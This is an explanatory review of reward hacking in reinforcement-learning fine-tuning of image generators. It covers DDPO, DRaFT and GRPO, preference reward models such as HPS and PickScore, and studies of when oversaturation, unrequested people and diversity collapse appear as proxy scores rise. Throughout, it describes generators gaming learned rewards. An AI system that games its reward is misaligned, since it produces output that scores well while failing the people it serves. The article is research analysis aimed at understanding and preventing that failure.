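# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of image generators: why it appears late in training and whether the reward model is to blame

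## How image generators are trained against preference scores

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers first train it to imitate a large collection of captioned images, but the resulting generator still makes mistakes such as drawing the wrong number of objects, distorting limbs, or using a style few people would choose. Since 2023, researchers have added a second training stage that uses reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, a separate network called a reward model gives each one a score meant to predict how much people would like it, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring images more likely.

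The preference score is a proxy for true quality, meaning how good people would judge the images to be. Developers use a proxy because a panel of judges can't rate every training image. For a while the score and the true quality rise together, but in many runs the score later keeps rising while the images get worse. This is called reward hacking, or over-optimisation. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the reward model or in the algorithm that optimises against it, and their arguments depend on details of how the training works.

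### From noise to image in steps

Most of the generators in question are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and clean it up over a few dozen passes through the network. Each pass is a denoising step. Flow matching is the easier of the two to write down. Take a real image $x_0$ and a sample of noise $x_1$, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

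The mixture is the image $x_0$ at $t=0$ and pure noise $x_1$ at $t=1$. The straight line between them has a constant velocity, $x_1 - x_0$. In training, the network receives the mixture, the time and the prompt, and the loss is the squared error of its predicted velocity. To make a new image, the sampler starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step backward along the velocity the network predicts. Suppose one number in the image should be 0.8 and the noise starts it at −0.4. The velocity is −1.2, and a step from $t=1$ to $t=0.9$ moves the number to −0.28. Diffusion models, the older family, predict the noise in the mixture instead, but *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that after some rescaling, the sampling update in both families adds the network's output times a step size to the current state.

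Many reinforcement learning methods need to know how probable each choice was, and for a finished image nobody can compute that probability. For a single denoising step it is easy. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treated the making of an image as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for a sequence of decisions:

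- The state is the prompt, the time and the half-cleaned image, $(c, t, x_t)$.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy, which assigns each action its probability, is the generator itself, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$.
- The reward is $r(x_0, c)$ for the finished image and zero at every step before that.

With a standard diffusion sampler, the policy is a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction, so its logarithm can be calculated exactly with little compute. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) lists three teams that published this idea in 2023, and Black and colleagues trace their derivation to earlier work by Fan and Lee.

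Flow models needed one more piece. Their usual sampler follows an ordinary differential equation, so a given starting noise always leads to the same image and there is nothing to explore along the way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced it with a stochastic equation:

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta(x_t,t) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

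The last term adds fresh noise at every step. The extra term in the brackets compensates for it, so the overall distribution of images at each time stays the same. Each step then samples from a Gaussian, as in diffusion. The amount of noise has to be tuned. In their experiments, too little slowed learning, and too much degraded the images until the reward fell to zero and training failed. They also found that training images could be rough. Using 10 denoising steps during training, instead of the 40 usually used by the finished generator, made training more than four times faster and left the final reward unchanged.

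### Scores learned from choices

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two images for one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. With $r_w$ for the winner's score and $r_l$ for the loser's:

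$$L = -\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_w - r_l)$$

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.7, the gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. If training widens the gap to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If the original two scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.97. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 23 has no meaning on its own. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of images unlike any in the dataset.

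Preference labels are noisy, especially when the two images are close in quality. In *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), annotator agreement was 93% on pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but 65% on pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Reinforcement learning mostly compares images that one generator made for the same prompt, so its comparisons are probably closer to the second case.

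The best-known scorers differ mainly in their underlying network. Three date from 2023, but researchers still train against them. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, built from a dataset of more than 500,000 choices by users of a web app. PickScore fine-tunes CLIP, a network that encodes a picture and a text separately and measures their match by an inner product. On held-out choices it reached 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for guessing. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, did not know what the user had in mind. HPSv2, by Wu and colleagues, also fine-tunes CLIP. ImageReward (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses BLIP, which lets image and text features interact before a small network produces the score. It predicted 65.1% of choices correctly,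 about the rate at which its annotators agreed with one another.

Newer scorers start from vision-language models, that is, language models that also take images as input. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, fine-tuned one called Qwen2-VL on 1.5 million pairs. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each score instead of a single number, which softens the effect of doubtful labels. They compared several scorers on the test pairs of their own dataset:

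| Scorer | Network underneath | Human choices collected | Accuracy on the HPSv3 test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with no preference training | CLIP | none | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | about 137,000 | 58.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | about 798,000 | 65.3% |
| PickScore | CLIP | over 500,000 | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | about 1.17 million | 76.9% |

This comparison favors HPSv3 because the test pairs come from its own dataset. On ImageReward's test pairs, its lead over ImageReward shrinks to less than two points. In ablations on HPSv3's own test, a CLIP-based scorer trained on the new data scored 63.5%, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL 66.3%, and the 7-billion version 76.9%. Switching the 7-billion model back to the ordinary pairwise loss lowered its score by 0.6 points. The size and type of network therefore accounted for most of the gain, and the refined loss for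 very little.

UnifiedReward (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025, *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*) is also a fine-tuned vision-language model, but it outputs its judgments as text. It was trained on about 236,000 examples from image and video tasks. It can act as a pointwise reward, which scores a single image, or as a pairwise reward, which picks the better of two. PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS models were trained on pairs of images but are used as pointwise rewards.

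Some rewards need no preference data. For lettering, Liu and colleagues ran text-reading software (OCR) on the image and set the reward to $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\mathrm{ref}},\,0)$, where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the text in the image into the text requested in the prompt, and $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A sign that reads OPFN instead of OPEN scores 0.75. For object counts, positions and colours, they used GenEval, a benchmark that checks images with an object detector. Its counting reward is $1 - |N_{\mathrm{gen}} - N_{\mathrm{ref}}|/N_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $N_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the number of objects in the image and $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is now the number requested, so an image with three giraffes instead of four also scores 0.75.

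Learned scores and rules are both imperfect proxies. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learned score is accurate only within the distribution of its training data, while a rule covers only one attribute of the picture. HPSv2 illustrates the first problem, since its training images were photographs and the output of four generators from around 2022. Learned scorers can be weak even at detecting ordinary errors. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) collected 202 pairs in which one image was clean and the other had a visible structural defect, such as an extra limb. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Counting ties as half, ImageReward got 68% and UnifiedReward 65%.

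### Three ways to raise the score

The method of Black and colleagues, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), needs nothing from the reward model except a number. Its basic form estimates how the expected reward $J$ changes with the weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

A policy gradient update changes the weights to make each step that led to an image more likely, in proportion to the finished image's score. The reward can be any number. Black and colleagues tried compressed file size, an aesthetic score, and the agreement between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image. DPOK, another 2023 method, combined a policy gradient with a penalty for moving away from the original model. It used ImageReward as its only reward and mostly trained a separate model for each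 prompt. Both methods are now outdated. Xue and colleagues describe them as unstable on sets of more than about 100 prompts, although Black and colleagues had trained on as many as 398.

Two other methods from 2023 use the reward model's gradient. A learned scorer is a differentiable network, so it is possible to compute how each weight of the generator should change to raise the score. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), from Xu and colleagues, runs most of the denoising without tracking gradients, stops at a random point in the last ten of 40 steps, predicts the finished image from there, and passes the gradient of that image's score back through that one step. It also includes the ordinary pretraining loss to slow overfitting. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which scores the fully denoised image and passes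 the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps. A shorter version, DRaFT-K, goes back through only the last $K$ steps, and surprisingly, $K=1$ was the most compute-efficient. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds noise to the finished image several times and sums the gradients, which reduces the variance of the estimate.

The gradient of a reward carries far more information than its value alone. DRaFT, which trains on the gradient, maximised one aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which uses only the value. Training on the gradient requires a differentiable reward, which rules out counting the edits needed to correct a misspelt sign.

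Current work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came over from language models. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought it to image generators in May 2025, and by March 2026 Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, counted more than 200 papers in the line of work that Flow-GRPO began. The generator makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt, and the algorithm rewards each by comparison with the others. The result is the advantage:

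$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four images score 22.0, 22.2, 22.4 and 22.6. Their mean is 22.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the two better images more likely and the two worse ones less likely. The advantages would be the same if the scores were ten times closer together, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking to this magnification.

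Flow-GRPO then maximises the following quantity, averaged over prompts and groups:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^i \hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of a denoising step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the image. It lets the algorithm take several updates from one batch of images. Clipping keeps those updates from going too far. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, a step from a well-scored image stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely, and a step from a badly scored image stops once it has become 20% less likely. If the generator makes fresh images for every update, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.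 The algorithm then reduces to a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty, according to *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026).

That penalty is the last term. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the generator $\pi_\theta$ from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the generator as it was before fine-tuning. Both take Gaussian steps with the same spread, so the divergence has a simple form:

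$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \bar x_\theta - \bar x_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

This is the squared distance between the two models' average next points, scaled by the noise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

DanceGRPO uses the same advantage and clipping as Flow-GRPO but leaves out the KL penalty by default, because Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it. Flow-GRPO's experiments did find a difference. DanceGRPO also starts all the images for a prompt from the same noise, since different starting noise had led to reward hacking in video training. It can combine several reward models by adding their advantages. In both methods, every denoising step of an image receives the same advantage, regardless of what that step contributed.

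### What counts as reward hacking

He and colleagues give a formal definition. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average reward that a generator $\pi$ earns. The proxy is hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

Under this definition, reward hacking means that at least one generator that maximizes the proxy is worse, by the true standard, than the model before fine-tuning. The definition concerns only the end point, so a run can improve the images for a long time before reaching a bad optimum. The definition is also stricter than everyday usage, in which people call it reward hacking as soon as quality falls while the proxy rises, even if the images are still better than they were at the start.

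The term "reward hacking" covers both a loss of image quality and a loss of diversity, and Flow-GRPO's runs without a KL penalty show each under a different reward. With GenEval as the reward, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, but image quality, as rated by the automatic judge DeQA, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With PickScore as the reward, the DeQA rating rose slightly, from 4.07 to 4.16, but the outputs converged on a single style and different starting noise gave nearly the same picture, a problem known as diversity collapse. A KL penalty largely prevented both harms.

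The formal definition of reward hacking can miss a loss of variety because it averages a reward over single images. A generator that always returned the same excellent image for a given prompt would earn a top score even from a perfect judge. Less varied images therefore don't imply that the proxy has diverged from true quality, as worse images would, and making a pointwise reward model more accurate would not obviously restore variety.

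DeQA was a held-out score in those runs, meaning one that training did not optimise. Researchers use held-out scores because human judgments are expensive, but they are only a rough check. Liu and colleagues suspect that image quality seemed unharmed in the PickScore run partly because PickScore overlaps with the metrics they used to check for harm.

The damage from reward hacking appears late in training, which is counted in steps that each update the generator's weights. "Late" can also refer to denoising steps, which are the stages in making a single image. A generator at training step 3,000 still goes through all its denoising steps for every picture. Xu and colleagues apply the reward at a late denoising step because the scores of unfinished images separated good images from bad ones only after about 30 of 40 steps. Liu, He and Li also describe denoising when they say that early steps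 set the overall structure and late ones refine detail.

### What each explanation predicts

Clark and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards". The strong form of this claim, the reward-ceiling view, is that the accuracy of the reward model, not the training algorithm, limits the quality that fine-tuning can reach. If this is right, a better reward model should delay or remove the damage without a change of algorithm. A bad reward model should also spoil the images in much the same way under every algorithm, so DDPO, GRPO and DRaFT should all produce the same garish colours, for example. If the algorithm is at fault, fixing it should remove the damage without any change to the reward model.

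These predictions are hard to test cleanly. A reward model is usually called better if it is more accurate on test pairs from existing generators, but training depends on its accuracy on the unusual images that optimisation produces. He and colleagues argue that larger reward models remain weak on such images. A new reward model could therefore score highest on every benchmark and still fail to delay the damage, and this would not refute the reward-ceiling view.

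Reward hacking can also appear later just because an algorithm learns more slowly. An algorithm that learns half as fast will take twice as many training steps to do the same damage, so it will look safer on a plot against training steps. Because DRaFT raises the proxy reward much faster than DDPO, comparing them at equal proxy reward, or at equal distance from the reference model, is more informative than comparing them at equal training time.

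Some experiments change both the reward model and the way advantages are calculated. Pref-GRPO presents its method as a fix for GRPO's advantages, but the method also replaces the pointwise reward model with a pairwise one, so its success could be evidence that either part was to blame for reward hacking.

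## What goes wrong in training runs, and when

Researchers can see reward hacking when they keep training a generator and track scores other than the one it is being trained to raise. The most detailed record of this comes from Hong and colleagues, who trained the same generator with four different rewards and tracked eight scores during training.

### One generator, four rewards

Their generator was Janus-Pro-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that builds a picture from discrete tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence. It has no denoising steps, but the loop of making images, scoring them and updating the weights is the same. Each run lasted about 3,000 training steps, or three passes through a set of prompts from an earlier project called T2I-R1. The rewards were:

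- HPS, the CLIP-based scorer trained on human choices
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt
- HPS and GDino together

Four of the eight tracked scores rate how good a picture looks: HPS, PickScore, DeQA and Aesthetic Score (a small network that predicts attractiveness from CLIP features). GDino, ORM and VQAScore rate how well the picture matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward rates both.

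Training on each reward raised that reward's score and the scores most like it. In the HPS run, HPS and Aesthetic Score rose while GDino and ORM clearly dropped. With GDino or ORM as the reward, the training score climbed steadily while HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA fell. The combined reward gave smaller and steadier gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The flat PickScore curve is the most informative of these results, because PickScore and HPS are both CLIP networks fine-tuned to predict which image people will choose. If the HPS run had made images that people like better, PickScore should have risen too.

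Hong and colleagues plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200, because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards. The collapse may have been a different kind of failure from reward hacking, in which the proxy reward keeps rising. If HPS fell along with everything else, the optimisation had broken down and the generator was no longer exploiting the reward. The stretch before the collapse is better evidence of hacking, because HPS rose while the match with the prompt got worse.

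The images changed in ways that fit each reward. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours that became oversaturated, and objects drifted from their requested positions. GDino and ORM produced plain scenes with the object in the middle, which matched the prompt better but looked less varied and less realistic. Adding GDino to HPS did not fix the oversaturation.

Structural defects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head, appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues built a detector for such defects, and its score did not improve meaningfully in any run with the existing rewards. Their curves therefore show that training left the defects in place, not that it caused them, which is a narrower claim than their description of a universal failure of current rewards. Similarly, HPS training moved the score on EvalAlign, a benchmark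 that rates how faithfully a picture matches reality, only from 0.764 to 0.757.

Training with the same reward, HPS, improved the realism of a weak generator but damaged that of a stronger one. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images, HPS training raised the 1B model's realism from 0.3550 to 0.4515. Hong and colleagues found that it lowered the 7B model's realism from 0.5470 to 0.4745, even though the aesthetic grade rose. If reward hacking means ending up worse than the reference model, only the 7B model qualifies on this measure.

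### A test with broken images

Hong and colleagues ran nine scorers, including their own defect detector, on the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images described earlier. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
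| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the accuracy from guessing would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so HPS and DeQA are not distinguishable from chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA are reliably worse than chance, which means they tend to score the flawed picture higher. GDino and UnifiedReward have low accuracy mainly because they often give both pictures the same score. When their scores differed, each was right about 78% of the time. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", GDino gave both pictures a perfect 1.0, and HPS gave the flawed one 0.2988 and the clean one 0.2795.

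The test shows that these scorers have a blind spot, but not that a generator will learn to exploit it. Reinforcement learning pushes a generator toward images that score higher than the others in their group, so if extra limbs don't affect the score, training neither encourages nor discourages them. That would explain why the defects in the HPS run neither went away nor obviously multiplied, while saturation, which HPS does reward, took over. Aesthetic Score is more worrying because it scored the flawed image higher in 58% of pairs. But the pairs don't show whether flawed images would also score higher within a group from one generator, or whether some easier trick would raise the score faster.

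The detector in the last row, ArtifactReward, is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully tuned question. It receives the image and a request to answer yes or no on whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the share of probability it puts on "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Hong and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and optimised the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model reviews samples of the images that the model misjudged with the current question, then rewrites the question. The procedure keeps the versions that give the correct labels the highest likelihood. The starting question asked only about artefacts that look unrealistic. One optimised version lists irregular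 lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate style. The paper doesn't say whether the tuning images were kept separate from the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat inflated.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the 1B model's realism on WISE from 0.4515 to 0.5760 and lowered its aesthetic grade from 0.6115 to 0.5470. How well the images matched their prompts barely changed. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic grade to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, part of the earlier aesthetic gain came from reward hacking. In the 7B model, adding ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.4745 to 0.6605, well above the untuned model's score.

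This is evidence for the reward-ceiling view, since changing the reward repaired much of the damage. It would be stronger if people had graded the images. GPT-4o and ArtifactReward are both vision-language models, so images that score well with one may score well with the other because of features that people don't value.

### The visible signs

Garish colour is the most commonly reported sign of reward hacking. In *E-GRPO* (2026), training on HPS alone gave oversaturated images, so the researchers added a CLIP reward to counter the effect. HPSv3 is far more accurate than its predecessor on its own test pairs, yet *FAIL* (2026) reports that optimising it alone caused severe oversaturation and unnatural fine-grained texture. The colour shift depends on the reward. Wang and colleagues, who developed Pref-GRPO, saw images turn unnaturally dark with UnifiedReward, and *Diffusion Reinforcement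 Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) treats the spread of white backgrounds as a symptom of reward hacking.

Reward hacking can also change what a picture contains. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the picture still scored highly. E-GRPO had a similar problem with a prompt for a jellyfish asleep in a space station, where human faces or humanoid shapes appeared. *AutoRubric-T2I* attributes this to a general bias in reward models towards human-centred compositions, bright light and sharp detail. That explanation is plausible, since two groups saw unrequested human features with different training methods.

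Rule-based rewards produce different defects. When the reward is for accurate lettering, *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes text spreading over more of the picture until the surrounding scene loses its richness and variety. The same paper found distinct horizontal and vertical stripes in images from DanceGRPO. Human taste is less able to explain the stripes, which might come from the optimisation.

A loss of variety can't be seen in a single image. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated 64 images per prompt and calculated the average perceptual distance between them. On GenEval prompts, the distance was 0.302 for untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M). It had fallen to 0.155 by the time Flow-GRPO had raised the model's GenEval accuracy to 95%, and it fell to 0.095 with a faster method called AWM.

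### When the damage appears

Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods describes reward hacking as a late-training problem, in which scores keep rising while images develop artefacts and oversaturated colours. Reports that give a time are less consistent. In the table below, the Janus-Pro date comes from Hong and colleagues, the FLUX.1-dev date from Wang and colleagues, and the lettering result from *GRPO-Guard*. The last row comes from *Explore or Converge?* (2026), in which Yan, Peng and colleagues used different rewards for different denoising stages.

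| Generator | Training reward | Algorithm | Reported damage | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS | Reinforcement learning on T2I-R1's prompts | Tracked scores collapse | Shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2 | GRPO | Oversaturation, quality collapses | Around step 160 |
| SD3.5-M or FLUX.1-dev | Accuracy of lettering | GRPO baselines | Text spreads over the image | Around the middle of training |
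| Stable Diffusion | Aesthetic Score | DDPO with stage-specific rewards | Slight decline in other scores | Late, once Aesthetic Score passes about 7 |

*AutoRubric-T2I* reports an unwanted person in an image at step 500. This example would fit badly in this table because step 500 is when the researchers looked at the picture, and the model may have started adding the person much earlier. Reported steps in this literature are often ambiguous in this way, since they can mark the first visible change, the point of total failure, or the last saved checkpoint.

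Whether reward hacking appears "late" also depends on how long researchers choose to train. If they stop a run when the images go bad, the damage will always be near the end. When a run fails within its first few dozen steps, researchers usually restart it with a lower learning rate and seldom report the failure in a paper. Published runs are therefore biased toward those that train for a long time before the images degrade.

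The claim that reward hacking appears late is still sensible if "late" means after a period of improvement rather than after a fixed number of steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a high proxy reward usually goes with real quality early in training, and stops doing so once optimisation has pushed the model toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. A collapse at step 160 can therefore be late if the first 100 steps helped.

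The pattern of early improvement followed by late reward hacking fits rewards for overall preference better than rewards based on narrow rules. There is no particular reason to expect a reward for correct spelling to make pictures more attractive at any stage. In Hong and colleagues' GDino and ORM runs, general-quality scores fell while the rewards were still rising steadily. The qualities that a rule ignores may never improve during training.

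### Why steps are a poor clock

Suppose each update moves the generator's weights by a distance $\eta$, set by the learning rate, in a roughly constant direction. After $n$ steps they have moved $\eta n$. For small movements, the KL divergence from the reference model grows with the square of that distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, f\, (\eta n)^2$$

Here $f$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to a change in that direction. If the damage starts at a fixed divergence, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps before it starts. Under this simple model, the FLUX.1-dev run that failed near step 160 would fail near step 320 at half the learning rate, with the same reward and algorithm.

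Larger groups of images per prompt also move the generator further toward high reward in the same number of steps, because their updates point in a more consistent direction. Updates based on only a few images are noisy, and the noise partly cancels out over successive updates. Larger groups also use more images per step. Some studies use 16 images per prompt and others use 24, and the number of prompts per step also varies.

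Methods can take very different amounts of training to reach similar scores. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) reports that its method reached an Aesthetic Score of 7.11 in 100 epochs (rounds of training), while DDPO with a KL penalty reached 6.93 in 400 and DRaFT with a KL penalty reached 6.78 in 2,000. The amount of work in an epoch also varies, and the three runs took about 91, 83 and 220 GPU hours. Passaro and colleagues report that RAM, at one setting of its penalty, reached 95% on GenEval about 44 times faster than Flow-GRPO. The two models had drifted almost equally far from the original, with Fréchet distances (FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images) of 113 and 114, but a plot of damage against training time would make RAM look much more dangerous.

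Distance from the reference model is a better measure of training progress because it is more closely tied to the suspected cause of hacking. A learned reward is reliable near the images it was trained on, and the distance roughly measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point. *ROCM* (2025) states that hacking arises when the generator strays too far from the reference model. Passaro and colleagues instead compare models at the first checkpoint that reaches a chosen reward, reasoning that hacking intensifies as optimisation continues. Together, the two measures show how far an algorithm must drift to achieve a given gain in reward.

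The KL penalty compares the denoising paths of the fine-tuned and original models, so it can register a change even when the finished images are the same. A given value also doesn't mean the same thing in every generator. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) trained two generators with DRaFT and found that the larger, SDXL, made good images at a KL setting of 10, while the smaller, Stable Diffusion 1.4, broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1.

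Measuring hacking by drift also risks circular reasoning. *DeRaDiff* (2026) grades three versions of SDXL as severely, moderately and mildly hacked, at regularisation strengths of 250, 500 and 750, and measures hacking by Fréchet distance from a model trained at a strength of 2,000. Passaro and colleagues also measure hacking by drift and loss of diversity. If damage is defined as drift, then drift predicts damage perfectly without explaining it. A generator also drifts when it learns to draw hands properly. Distance is useful as the horizontal axis of a plot, but the vertical axis has to measure damage in another way, ideally by people's judgments.

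### One reward model judging another

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking by human judgment, but most studies use additional automated scorers instead of human raters. The usual choices are PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and Aesthetic Score, which were trained for closely related purposes, several of them on the same kind of data. When training exploits a bias they share, all their scores rise. He and colleagues acknowledge that even their method, which is meant to prevent hacking, depends on auxiliary reward models to estimate uncertainty.

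*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained SD3.5-M on PickScore with a separate reward for each denoising step. The resulting model scored higher than Flow-GRPO on PickScore (24.64 against 23.31), Aesthetic Score (6.35 against 5.92) and ImageReward (1.41 against 1.28). It scored lower on DeQA (4.06 against 4.22), which rates image quality and isn't trained to predict preferences. We can't tell from these scores whether the pictures are more beautiful but slightly rougher in rendering, or whether the model learned a hack that three related scorers reward.

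A generator can score well on ImageReward even after its outputs lose diversity. Flow-GRPO's run on PickScore without a KL penalty ended in diversity collapse, yet its ImageReward was 1.24, far above the untuned model's 0.87 and close to the 1.28 of the healthier run with the penalty.

Related scorers don't always agree either. Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until each model had an Aesthetic Score near 6.0, then compared the results on other measures. Five of the seven appear here. LPIPS measures perceptual difference between images, so a higher value means more variety.

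| Model | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.601 |
| B2Diff | 6.03 | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.647 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 21.41 | 0.723 | 0.548 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.517 |
| SGPO (Yan and colleagues' method) | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.653 |

TDPO did no harm as measured by PickScore, but it did the most harm of any method as measured by ImageReward, and Yan and colleagues say its pictures stopped matching their prompts. For three of the seven methods, one of these scores rates the generator as better than the original and the other rates it as worse. Two studies that each used only one of the scores could therefore have reached opposite conclusions. The table also weakens the case for the strong form of the reward-ceiling view, because methods that pushed the same reward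 to nearly the same level had very different side effects.

Even the same scorer can give the same model different scores. When Deng and colleagues re-ran UnifiedReward on Flow-GRPO's released model, they got 3.38, while the original paper had reported 3.66. They suspect a software or model update. The untuned generator's score also dropped, from 3.33 to 3.06. These drops are almost as large as the improvement from training, so scores from different papers can't safely be plotted together.

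The choice of test prompts can also hide damage. Flow-GRPO and DenseGRPO measure image quality on DrawBench, a general set of prompts, even when the training prompts were all about lettering or object counts. Passaro and colleagues measured diversity on both general and training-style prompts. With lettering as the reward and a weak penalty, RAM's diversity fell by half on lettering prompts, from 0.258 to 0.128, but only from 0.274 to 0.245 on DrawBench. If image quality behaves like diversity here, the standard test on DrawBench would understate the damage on the kind of prompts used in training.

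Some measures don't use preference models. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness, all computed directly from the pixels. These measures would detect the garish colours and white backgrounds with little computation, and biases shared by preference models can't affect them, but they would not detect a third arm.

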